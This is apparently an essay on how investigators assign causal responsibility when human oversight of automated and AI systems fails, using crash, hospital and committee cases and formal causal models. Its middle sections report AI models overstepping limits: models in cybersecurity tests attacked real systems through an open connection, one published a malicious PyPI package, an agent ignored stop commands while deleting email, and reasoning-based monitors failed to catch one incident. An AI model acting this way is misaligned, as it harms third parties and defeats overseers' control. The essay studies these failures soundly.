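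Moving the test usually also changes whose conduct is at issue. The person who could have connected the limit was not the person watching the screen that morning. In Tempe, the operator had time to act, but Uber's earlier choices also matter. The company had programmed its software to wait one second before braking when it recognised an emergency, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It is hard to say how much a second person would have helped, since their main job was to make notes on a laptop. But the NTSB considered the second person an extra safeguard who might have spotted the danger, or at least reminded the operator of her duties.

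Uber could also have checked its operators more often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators on in-car video breaking its rule against phone use, and it dismissed nine of them. But it reviewed the video only occasionally, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. On the trip that ended in the crash, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. If she had done the same on earlier trips, a single review would probably have revealed it.

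The same move can be necessary when the time window was long but an attentive person would not have understood what they were watching. In its September 2026 account of four incidents, Anthropic describes how its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time for somebody to step in.

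Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only when it searched old records in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that until then, the company had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

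In the incident that worries Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. To do so, it needed an account, which required an email address. It first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Someone who followed the log and understood these steps could have prevented the harm by stopping the run before the model published anything. After publication, they would have needed to get the package removed, because stopping the model would have left it online. The package stayed there for about an hour, until PyPI's own security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it.

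A person watching the log would probably not have understood what was happening. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection, and the model kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. A watcher who believed the same thing would have seen the attacks as part of the exercise, which was designed for attacking targets. Anthropic later tried out new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed this incident because they treated everything as simulated, based on that reasoning. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

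Checking the connection before the tests would have required no such insight. Anyone who tried to reach the internet from the test machine would have succeeded, and could then have closed the connection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The company is judging its own conduct, but the reasoning is sound, because the models used a connection that was already open. The same argument would be weaker for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because they escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

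Anthropic could also have written clearer instructions. In July it thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said which systems were part of the exercise. It later restarted models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. These experiments changed the evidence in the middle of a run, so they did not directly test different opening instructions, but they suggest that clearer instructions would have been more likely to prevent Opus 4.7's attack than Mythos 5's.

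An investigator can rerun an AI system, though not a human overseer's decisions, to see how much the outcome depended on luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped an attack on its own after it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued. An investigator who relied only on the original run might conclude that human oversight was unnecessary because the model would have stopped anyway.

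### Authority and a control that worked

An overseer who notices the problem in time still needs the means to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

In Tempe, the operator's controls worked. She could take over immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and her late steering did disengage the software. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The operator also had the authority to take over, since doing so in an emergency was her job.

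Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had authority over her AI agent and was paying attention to it, but her first attempts to stop it failed. Goldman (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, began deleting her email although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost that instruction when it condensed its record of earlier messages, and it kept deleting email despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

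Yue thought she could stop the agent by typing a message, but the control that worked was in another place. In a case like this, the investigator has to count the time it takes to reach the working control. If the owner had been in another city, the same emails might have been lost whether or not she was paying attention. The investigator could also apply the test to the earlier choice to let the agent delete messages. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, and she called relying on that a beginner's mistake. If the agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, her attention and running speed would not have mattered.

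Some controls work but do something the overseer does not expect. NHTSA's review of Autopilot includes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while the automatic speed control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's input. Attention alone would not have protected drivers who thought the car was still steering, so the investigator has to ask whether an attentive driver would have noticed that the automatic steering was off.

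To find out whether a control would have worked, the investigator should test it under the conditions of the accident. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and then gave inaccurate reports, so a test when trading was light would have been misleading. For an AI agent, this means sending the stop command to a copy of the system in the middle of a long task and counting how many more actions the copy takes before it stops. If the command fails in the test, and the overseer never tried it during the accident, the harm was overdetermined.

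Authority is harder to test, because written rules may differ from what people could really do. A hospital's rules may allow pharmacists to block any order, while in practice doctors overrule them. The investigator can check this by looking at earlier attempts. Suppose pharmacists at this hospital blocked 40 orders in the past year because of kidney function, and doctors reinstated 30 of them unchanged. A block would then probably not have kept this patient from getting the drug. But those 30 orders may have carried little risk, so the investigator should look first at the cases in which the dose was as dangerous as this patient's.

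## When several failures would each have been enough

When a harm is overdetermined, as when the pharmacist never opened the record and the command to reject the order also did not work, the but-for test identifies neither failure as a cause. Yet the patient would have been fine if the pharmacist had opened the record and the command had worked, so an investigator needs another way to judge the two failures.

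### Two pharmacists

Suppose instead that the hospital sends every order to two pharmacists who work separately. Either would have seen the kidney result by opening the record, but neither opens it. Whether each lapse made a difference depends on how many objections it takes to stop an order.

| Pharmacists who object | One objection is enough | Two objections are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Order stopped | Order stopped |
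| One | Order stopped | Patient gets the drug |
| Neither | Patient gets the drug | Patient gets the drug |

The bottom row shows what happened. The but-for test changes one pharmacist's conduct and leaves the other's as it was, which moves us up one row. If one objection is enough to save the patient, each lapse passes the test and both are causes. Neither pharmacist can reply that the other should have caught the error, because the other did not. If two objections are needed, moving up one row changes nothing and neither lapse passes, although objections from both pharmacists would have saved the patient.

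A hospital might require two objections to stop an order, so that pharmacists stop fewer sound orders. The structure is the same when a pharmacist fails to object and the stop command also doesn't work, because stopping the order requires both an objection and a working command.

In 2025, a Florida jury held both the driver and Tesla liable for a fatal crash. The legal scholar Richard Wright (2025) describes the case in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*. The driver bent down to pick up his phone and missed a stop sign at a T-junction. The car's automatic braking did not save the victims, because Tesla let drivers override it by pressing the accelerator. Wright agrees with the verdict, since either an attentive driver or a car that braked despite the accelerator could alone have prevented the crash. He is more cautious about Tesla's failure to make drivers watch the road, which passes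 the but-for test only if a driver who was watching would have noticed the junction and braked in time.

Before deciding that two failures were each enough to cause the harm, an investigator should check whether one influenced the other. If one pharmacist's objection appears on the other's screen, it might have prompted the other to open the record, and one pharmacist's care would then have been enough to protect the patient. Or a pharmacist may have stopped opening records because the reject command had not worked for weeks. If the pharmacist would have kept opening them had the command worked, the broken command passes the but-for test after all.

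### Brakes, buttons and sharks

Lawyers have long discussed this problem through *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a car-rental case decided by the Supreme Court of Alabama. Saunders System rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit a woman named Adams. She sued the company for renting out a car with defective brakes. The evidence about the brakes conflicted, and some of it suggested that Green had sped over a crowded crossing without ever trying to use them. The court held that a rental company must take reasonable care to check its cars. But it overturned the judgment for Adams because the trial judge had refused to give the jury two instructions that the company was entitled to if Green had never tried to brake.

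Nobody established that the brakes were defective, and Wright admits that he and others described the case wrongly. He now says the court held that the evidence did not prove a defect, which is also not quite right, because the court reversed over the missing instructions. In the version that scholars discuss, the brakes would have failed but the driver never used them, so care by the company or the driver alone could not have saved Adams.

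*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio (2004), describes a leak at a chemical plant that will cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the explosion follows. In a variant, a machine is supposed to press the second button, but that button jams. The worker in the variant who ignores the first button is in the same position as a pharmacist who does not look when the reject command happens to be broken.

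*A good cause* (Sartorio, 2023) retells a third case, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A strong swimmer sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have attacked him before he could reach the child. Many philosophers judge that he is not responsible for the child's death, though he is responsible for not trying to prevent it.

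### Keeping the but-for test

One response is to keep the but-for test and accept that sometimes no single failure caused the harm. This gives the usual answer about the swimmer. It also correctly identifies what would have prevented the harm, since repairing the brakes alone would not have saved Adams. Similarly, a hospital that retrains its pharmacists but leaves the reject command broken has not protected the next patient.

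Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts chose the counterfactual test for most cases, including those with multiple alleged causes. The test can usually handle such cases because most harms with several causes resemble the Tesla crash, where preventing any one of the failures would have prevented the harm.

The test does much worse when two people neglect their duties and either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Open Casebook's *XIV. Causation* explains that courts tend not to let two such people avoid liability by blaming each other, because more negligence would then produce less liability. Otherwise, a hospital that had neglected one safeguard could even protect itself from liability by neglecting another.

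### The NESS test

Wright developed a less demanding test from earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, sets it out: a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The initials of "necessary element of a sufficient set" give the NESS test its name. If two objections are needed to stop an order, the test applies to one of the pharmacists, Ana, as follows:

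1. The investigator lists actual conditions that together guaranteed the harm. The system ordered a toxic dose, the order would go through unless both pharmacists objected, the nurse would give whatever went through, and Ana did not object.
2. The investigator crosses out Ana's failure. The remaining conditions no longer guarantee the harm, because they leave open whether both pharmacists objected.
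3. Ana's failure was necessary to that set, so it was a cause.

The list leaves out the failure of the other pharmacist, Ben, even though it happened. If the list included it, the harm would follow even without Ana's failure, so her failure would not be a necessary part of the list. A separate list with Ben's failure in place of Ana's shows that his was a cause too. By the same reasoning, both workers' failures to press their buttons were causes, and so were the bad brakes and the driver's failure to use them.

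Unfortunately, it also counts the swimmer as a cause. A drowning child will die if nobody tries to rescue them, so a list of conditions sufficient for the death need not mention the sharks. Likewise, a worker who ignores one button counts as a cause even if the other button has jammed.

Sartorio thinks any view with this result implies far too many causes. If the swimmer caused the child's death, then a surgeon who does not operate on an inoperable tumour caused the patient's death, even if the surgeon knew an operation would be useless. She argues that similar reasoning would make almost any omission a cause of almost anything that followed it. An investigator can ignore most of these examples, because an investigation of oversight concerns only lapses, and nobody's role requires a useless operation. But a lifeguard has a duty to respond to a drowning child. Under the basic NESS test, a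 lifeguard who had ignored this child would count as a cause of a death that no lifeguard could have prevented.

### The Restatement's rule

Section 27 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, covers such cases. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) quotes the rule, under which each of several acts counts as a cause if it alone would have been a factual cause of the same physical harm at the same time. The rule follows *Anderson*, an old case about fires. In the standard illustration, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed.

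To apply the rule to Ana, an investigator supposes that Ben had objected. Ana's failure would then have passed the but-for test, so it counts as a cause. Ben's failure counts for the same reason. A court would have to read "acts" as including failures to act, but otherwise the rule fits the two pharmacists well.

The rule is harder to apply when one of the failures was nobody's fault, as when lightning disables the reject command. In *Damages*, Sebok (2024) distinguishes harms with two wrongful causes from harms with one wrongful and one innocent cause, and explains that section 27 leaves the division of damages to a later part of the Restatement. That part makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages, and it treats the combination of a wrongful and an innocent cause separately. A finding that the pharmacist's lapse was a cause would therefore not determine who pays.

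The rule also assumes that both failures would have caused the harm at the same time. If one took effect before the other could, the case is one of pre-emption, which the rule does not cover. Investigators can often find out which of two fires reached a house first, but it is not even clear what they should look for when comparing two failures to act.

### Why failures to act are harder to put in order

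In a standard example that Sartorio uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the glass, and Billy's flies through the empty space. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the break, because Billy's rock would have broken the window anyway. But anyone who follows the rocks can see that Suzy broke it. Under the NESS test, Suzy's throw caused the break and Billy's did not, because conditions sufficient for Billy to break the window would have to include his rock hitting the glass, which never happened.

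The only physical process in the braking case is the car's movement towards Adams, which looks the same whether we call the cause the driver's failure to brake or the company's failure to inspect the brakes.

The legal scholar David Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, shows why even a single omission is harder to judge than an act: the investigator must also ask about things that did not happen. Suppose a railway was wrong to run a steam train in dangerous weather. The investigator asks whether a spark from the train landed on the first plant to burn and started the fire. If the railway's fault was instead that it fitted no spark arrester, the investigator must also ask whether an arrester would have caught that spark. If the fault was the manufacturer's failure to warn the railway, the investigator must further ask whether the railway would have read the warning and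 acted on it.

Cases with two omissions pose another difficulty, because the effect of taking one precaution depends on whether the other is taken too. For example, a manufacturer might leave a safety instruction off a label that the user doesn't read. David Fischer says such cases are common but "devilishly difficult to recognize", and that courts can resolve them satisfactorily only by considering policy as well as facts.

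Wright has tried to use the facts to rank the two failures, but he has changed his mind about which comes first. Enno Fischer recounts that in 2011 Wright gave priority to the driver's failure. Braking starts with a foot on the pedal, so the driver interrupted the process before the condition of the brakes could matter. By 2022 Wright gave priority to the defective brakes instead. He explains in his 2025 note that the defect had already made braking impossible: "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

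Both versions have a built-in bias when applied to oversight. An overseer has to notice a problem before using a control, so under Wright's earlier approach the cause would always be the overseer's inattention rather than a broken control. Under his later approach it would nearly always be the broken control, because a control that broke last week had failed from the start, while an overseer who has not yet looked can still look until the time window closes. Whether the pharmacist was a cause would depend on which approach the investigator preferred, even on the same evidence.

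Enno Fischer doubts that either failure has priority. Wright had compared the braking case to a fielder who catches a ball on its way to a window. We readily say that the fielder saved the window if a second fielder was standing behind the first, but not if there was a solid brick wall there, because the ball could never have got through. Fischer thinks broken brakes are more like the wall, since nobody can realistically imagine them working. He argues that the two failures have the same causal standing as people usually describe the case, and that only further facts could distinguish them.

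His suggestions about which facts would do so are useful to an investigator:

- **Another way to prevent the harm.** If the driver could have steered around Adams, the driver's conduct made a difference whatever state the brakes were in. Similarly, if the pharmacist could have telephoned the ward, the dead reject command does not excuse the failure to look.
- **A link between the failures.** A driver who knew the brakes were bad may have had no reason to press the pedal.
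- **A mistake about one of the failures.** If the brakes worked, only the driver's failure remains.

Enno Fischer also discusses a painter who throws a spray can into the rubbish without reading its label. The can explodes when someone burns the rubbish. The label had a conspicuous warning about fumes but none about fire. Most people in one survey thought the missing warning took priority over the painter's failure to read the label. One explanation is that a conspicuous warning about explosions would have caught the painter's eye.

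The same question arises when an AI system gives no alarm and its overseer is not watching. The missing alarm passes the but-for test if the alarm the system should have given would have brought the overseer's attention back. A siren would have done so, but the overseer would have missed a line of grey text in the corner of a screen. An investigator can check whether people would notice the alarm by setting it off while they are doing something else.

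### Treating the failures as a group

Sartorio offers a different solution. She argues that when one button jams, a worker who fails to press the other button does not cause the explosion, because pressing it would not have prevented the explosion. What a worker causes cannot depend on whether the other failure is a machine's or a person's, so when neither worker presses a button, neither individually causes the explosion. But both are surely responsible for it, because otherwise each could use the other's wrongdoing as an excuse. She concludes that people can be responsible for a harm they did not cause.

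A defender of the NESS test would reject Sartorio's starting point and say that the worker is a cause even when the other button jams. The disagreement is about whether a failure can cause a harm that the missing action could not have prevented. The case of the swimmer is good evidence for her view, because most people are reluctant to say that he caused the death.

She argues instead that the explosion was caused by the workers' joint failure to press both buttons, which occurs if at least one of them does not press. She compares this to a concertgoer offending someone by not clapping. Clapping takes two hands, and it would be odd to ask which hand's stillness caused the offence. Each worker is responsible for the joint failure and, through it, for the explosion.

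This explanation could apply to too many cases. The window would not have broken if neither Suzy nor Billy had thrown a rock, but that is no reason to blame them jointly when Suzy's rock broke it. In her later paper, Sartorio therefore uses joint explanations only when no individual explanation works.

An investigator can put this into practice with a second round of the but-for test. If no single lapse passes, the investigator looks for the smallest group of lapses without which the patient would have been unharmed. It has to be the smallest group, or someone could add an irrelevant lapse, such as the pharmacist's late return from lunch, and call it part of the cause. The group should also contain only lapses, so that the test leaves the sharks and lightning in place. With these limits, the method picks out the two pharmacists, the two workers, and the company together with the driver. It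 clears the swimmer and the worker whose colleague's button jammed by accident. If someone had wrongly released the sharks to stop any rescue, as in another of Sartorio's examples, the method would pick out that person and the swimmer together.

Canadian law sometimes considers wrongdoers as a group. According to Slaw's *The Zen of Petard Hoisting and Maintenance*, an injured person can in exceptional cases succeed by showing that the loss would not have occurred but for the negligence of two or more people, if it is impossible to show which of them was the but-for cause. The rule was designed for uncertainty about who did the damage. There is no such uncertainty about the two pharmacists, so the rule supports the method only by analogy.

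The weak point of the group method is that whether the pharmacist is cleared depends on why the reject command didn't work. If a technician forgot to reconnect it, the pharmacist and the technician form a group. If a part failed through nobody's fault, the pharmacist is cleared, despite having behaved the same way. Sartorio accepts this as a kind of moral luck. Investigators should therefore find out why the control failed before they judge the overseer. They will often find a person behind the failure, because someone usually had the job of testing the control.

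### Copies, backups and committees

AI systems create new versions of these structures, partly because one model can fill several roles. Suppose a hospital replaces Ben with a second AI system that reviews the first one's orders. An order stops only if both Ana and the reviewing system object, and neither does. If the reviewing system's mistake is like a jammed button, Ana is cleared, and the hospital has made her less answerable by replacing her colleague with software. If someone chose the reviewing system without testing it on patients with kidney failure, that lapse and Ana's failure to object form a group.

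People may not judge the two failures by the same standard. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) found that participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI even when both performed the same action. Their scenarios involved bank hacking, with one party instructing the other, so the result may not apply to missed checks. But it gives an investigator reason to ask whether the verdict on Ana would be the same if Ben had made the mistake instead of the software.

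Suppose three copies of the same model review each medication order, any one of them can stop it, and all three approve a toxic dose. Formally, each approval passes the but-for test, because a single objection would have saved the patient. But if the copies share a blind spot, it makes little sense to imagine one objecting while the others approve. The investigator should treat their approvals as one failure and ask what would have happened with a model that lacked the blind spot.

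The hospital may have expected much more protection than it got. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss the same error one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Counting the copies as three separate checks could itself be a lapse, and it passes the but-for test if the hospital would otherwise have added a different kind of reviewer that would have caught the dose.

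Suppose one AI agent sends the toxic order while a standby agent waits to send the same order if the first fails. The agents are like Suzy and Billy, except that Billy never throws his rock. The log shows that only the first agent's order reached the nurse, so the standby agent did not cause the harm.

Whether the overseer's lapse made a difference depends on whether the standby agent's orders went to the same overseer. If the overseer had blocked the first order, the standby agent would have sent it again. If the same overseer would have reviewed that second order, proper checking would have stopped it too, so the lapse made a difference. If the standby agent's orders bypassed review, blocking the first order would not have prevented the harm. The lapse then forms a group with the hospital's failure to put the standby agent under review, because correcting both would have prevented the harm.

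In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose software that automates part of this work for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and records which earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, the software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then replays the incident with the remaining candidates changed to see whether the harm still happens. It treats a supervisor's failure to send a halt when it should have as a possible cause in its own right. Du and Chen designed it because earlier methods look for a single culprit. On one benchmark, the best of those methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

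When two agents acted and one pre-empted the other, we can identify which one caused the harm by discarding the commands that had no effect. This method can't rank two halt commands that nobody sent, because neither left a message to trace. The software also can't exactly replay a human supervisor's decision.

Suppose five people review an AI agent's plan, and three objections are needed to block it. All five approve the plan without reading it. Blocking it would have required three of them to read it and object, so any three lapses together pass the but-for test, but one or two do not. There are ten such groups of three, and each reviewer belongs to six of them. If two reviewers had read the plan and objected, each of the other three lapses would pass the test alone, because one more objection would have blocked the plan.

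A careless reviewer's causal role can therefore change with the votes of colleagues the reviewer never consulted. It also depends on the committee's voting rule. If any one reviewer could have blocked the plan, all five lapses would be but-for causes. An investigator needs to know the voting rule and every reviewer's vote before judging any one reviewer's causal role.

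## Testing the lapse in a causal model

A causal model can help an investigator keep track of what depends on what when several reviewers, voting rules and backups are involved. It is a set of variables with equations that describe how some of them depend on others. The investigator can change one value and calculate what would have followed. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based a definition of causation on such models, and Halpern and Hana Chockler later added a measure of how close each cause came to being decisive.

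### The two pharmacists as equations

The case of Ana and Ben needs three variables:

- A is 1 if Ana fails to object to the order, and 0 if she objects.
- B is 1 if Ben fails to object, and 0 if he objects.
- H is 1 if the drug harms the patient, and 0 if it does not.

If one objection is enough to stop the order, the patient is harmed only when both pharmacists fail, so H = min(A, B). If two objections are needed, a failure by either pharmacist lets the order through, so H = max(A, B). In both versions, both pharmacists failed and the patient was harmed, so A = 1, B = 1 and H = 1.

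*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, because the values on the right determine the value on the left but not the reverse. To work out what would have happened if Ana had objected, the investigator sets A to 0, leaves B alone and recalculates H.

The model also takes some facts as given, such as the toxic dose and the nurse's habit of giving whatever comes through. Halpern calls these facts the context. The test never changes them, so the verdict can depend on which facts are included in the context.

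### What counts as a cause

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let M be the model, u the context, X = x the supposed cause and φ the harm. The symbol ⊨ means "makes it true that", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and an arrow means that the investigator sets a variable to a value. X = x is a cause of φ if three conditions hold:

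1. **(M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.** The supposed cause and the harm both happened.
2. **(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ**, for some other value x′ and some set of variables W whose actual values were w. If the investigator changes X while holding W at its actual values, the harm does not occur.
3. **X is minimal.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can stand for several variables at once, and W can be empty. If X is a single variable and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

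When one objection is enough to prevent the harm, changing A to 0 gives H = min(0, 1) = 0, so Ana's failure is a cause. Ben's is too, by the same reasoning. When two objections are needed, changing A alone gives H = max(0, 1) = 1, and holding B at its actual value makes no difference, so Ana's failure is not a cause by itself. Changing A and B together gives H = 0, so the two failures are jointly a cause. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

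This matches the method of looking for the smallest group of lapses, except that Halpern does not require every member of the group to be a lapse. The two earlier versions of the definition counted each failure as a full cause, as the NESS test does, because they let the investigator change Ben's conduct while testing Ana's. Halpern acknowledges that some people may prefer that answer. The new version has the advantage of distinguishing cases where either person could have prevented the harm from cases where both had to act.

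Beckers and colleagues use a version of the definition that names the alternative, in which X = x *rather than* X = x′ caused one outcome rather than another. Here x′ can stand for what the reference overseer would have done.

Holding variables at their actual values matters in cases of pre-emption. Under the but-for test, Ana's lapse is not a cause if a standby agent would have sent the same order, without review, after she blocked the first one. But the standby agent's order never reached the nurse. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and supposes that Ana objected, no order arrives and the patient is safe, so her lapse is a cause. By the same reasoning, Suzy's rock is the cause of the broken window.

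That is a reasonable account of how the drug reached the patient, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether Ana could have prevented the harm. It depends on the standby agent staying idle in the situation the hospital installed it for. An investigator who uses Halpern's definition should therefore report both what they held fixed and the but-for result.

### Degree of responsibility

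Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the supposed cause. Anything that is not a cause under the original definition has a degree of 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree is 1.

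When one objection would have stopped the order, nothing else has to change before Ana's failure matters, so her degree of responsibility is 1, and so is Ben's. When two objections are needed, Ben must object first, so each has a degree of 1/2. For the committee of five that needs three objections to block a plan, the degree depends on how many reviewers objected:

| Reviewers who objected | Others who must also object (k) | Degree for each reviewer who did not object |
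|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are not shares of the responsibility and need not add up to 1. If all five reviewers approve the plan, their degrees add up to 5/3. If either pharmacist could have stopped the order, the pharmacists' degrees add up to 2. If both must object to stop it, their degrees happen to add up to 1, but that does not mean each pharmacist should pay half the damages.

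Degrees can also hide differences between people. Suppose a technician forgot to reconnect the reject command and neither pharmacist objected to the order. The patient would have been safe if the technician had reconnected the command and either pharmacist had objected. All three get a degree of 1/2, although the harm could have been prevented without Ana but not without the technician.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism using an example that has the same structure. It proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit within a group. To calculate it here, we imagine correcting the three failures one at a time, in every possible order, and credit whichever correction finally saves the patient. The technician gets 2/3 and each pharmacist gets 1/6. These numbers are shares, so they suit comparisons within one incident.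 Chockler and Halpern's degrees are better for comparing incidents, because a degree of 1 always means the person's conduct was decisive.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. But k counts every change equally, so a colleague opening a record and a hospital replacing its entire ordering system would each count as one. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, so the degree does not measure moral responsibility.

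Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew through a separate "degree of blame". This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose one objection is enough to stop an order, one order in 100 is faulty, and Ben catches 60% of faulty orders. Before Ana approves an unread order, the chance that her approval will be decisive is 0.01 × 0.4, so her degree of blame is 0.004. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might argue for using what the person *should* have known. By that standard, Ana's degree of blame for approving this dose would be 0.4, because she would have known it was toxic if she had opened the record.

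### When nobody could have detected the error

Now suppose there is only one pharmacist, who approves the order without reading it, and the laboratory has not entered the kidney result. Let L be 1 if the pharmacist does not open the record, and let D be 1 if nobody could detect the error from the record. Either condition is enough for the harm, so H = max(L, D). In the actual case, L and D are both 1.

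If D could have been different, this case has the same structure as the one in which two objections are needed. Changing L alone leaves H at 1, but changing L and D together brings it to 0, so the lapse is part of a cause, with a degree of 1/2. If the investigator instead puts D into the context, D stays at 1 and nothing the pharmacist does can change H. The lapse is then not part of a cause, and its degree is 0.

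A third model leads to another answer. It adds a variable V, which is 1 if the pharmacist opens the record and misses the error, so that H = max(L, V). The model describes the same dependence in more detail. The pharmacist never opened the record, so V's actual value was 0. If the investigator holds V at 0 and supposes that the pharmacist opened the record, H becomes 0, and the lapse is a cause by itself.

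| How the model treats the undetectable error | Status of the lapse | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| As something that could have been otherwise | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| As fixed | Not a cause | 0 |
| With "looked and missed it" held at "no" | A cause | 1 |

The last of these models is the easiest to reject because it includes a case in which the pharmacist looks for an invisible error and finds it. Chockler and Halpern suggest ruling out such unreasonable combinations, and doing so brings the degree back to 1/2 or 0, depending on how the model treats D.

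The definition gives no basis for choosing between those two. Halpern says that there is not necessarily a "right" model, and he considers this an advantage because people can then argue openly about which model better describes the world. That is fair, but an investigator who builds the model after deciding whom to blame can obtain either answer, so a degree of 1/2 is only as well justified as the reasons for letting D vary.

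One possible reason to let a variable vary is that the alternative is normal. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote is part of the cause of the drinker's survival only if we compare what happened with a world in which someone poisoned the coffee, and that world can be excluded as less normal. By this standard, D should vary if the laboratory usually enters results by morning. However, a sea without sharks is also more normal than one with sharks, so the lazy swimmer would be part of the cause of the child's death even though he could not have reached the child.

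A better reason to let D vary is that the obstacle was itself somebody's lapse, as with the broken reject command. D should vary if a laboratory worker forgot to enter the result. When the investigator is judging the pharmacist, D should stay fixed if the test takes six hours and nobody could have run it sooner. A hospital that wants to prevent the next injury could still let D vary in a separate model, since the hospital might buy a faster test. The investigator should state the model's purpose and the reason for fixing each fact before calculating anything.

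### Errors the AI never referred to a person

In some systems, the overseer sees only the cases that the AI refers to them. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a causal model to sort the errors of such a system. They compare it with one in which a human decides every case. An error is "inevitable" if the human-only system would have made it too, and "avoidable" if it would not. They then assign responsibility as follows:

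- **Avoidable errors:** the AI, and whoever designed the mechanism for flagging difficult cases.
- **Inevitable errors that the AI flagged:** the human who made the decision.
- **Inevitable errors that the AI did not flag:** the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism.

They tried this on the task of detecting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays. A simple neural network decided the cases in which it was confident and passed the rest to a stronger network that stood in for the human. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The simple network had passed on only two of these 158 cases, so if a real overseer had been asleep throughout, the lapse would have made no difference to the other 156.

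Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of the 83 unflagged inevitable errors may seem counterintuitive, because flagging them would not have changed the outcome. They argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. This is a good reason to say that the AI or its designer fell below a standard, but not to say that either caused the error. It is simpler to record the failure to flag and, separately, that it made no difference.

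Qi and colleagues call a person's error "inevitable" if that person would have made it anyway, even if someone else could have caught it. If a careless doctor would have misread an X-ray with or without the AI, the error is inevitable in their sense, although a careful doctor might have read it correctly. The experiment could not explore this difference, because a neural network does not get tired or skip an image to save time. To test a doctor's lapse, the investigator would have to compare the doctor with a reference overseer who also sees only what the AI flags.

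### Replaying the incident

When an incident involves an AI system, an investigator can sometimes check the causal model's answer by rerunning the incident with one change. Audita, software by Du and Chen, applies Halpern's 2015 definition of causation to the commands whose effects reached the outcome, and reports a cause only if a replay confirms it.

Audita's model includes a variable for a required halt that nobody sent. Suppose a sensor records a person entering a robot's work area, the supervisor fails to send the required halt, and the robot keeps moving and injures the person. Either sending the halt or removing the agent's command to move would have prevented the injury, so the missing halt and the command both have a degree of 1, even though only the supervisor broke a rule.

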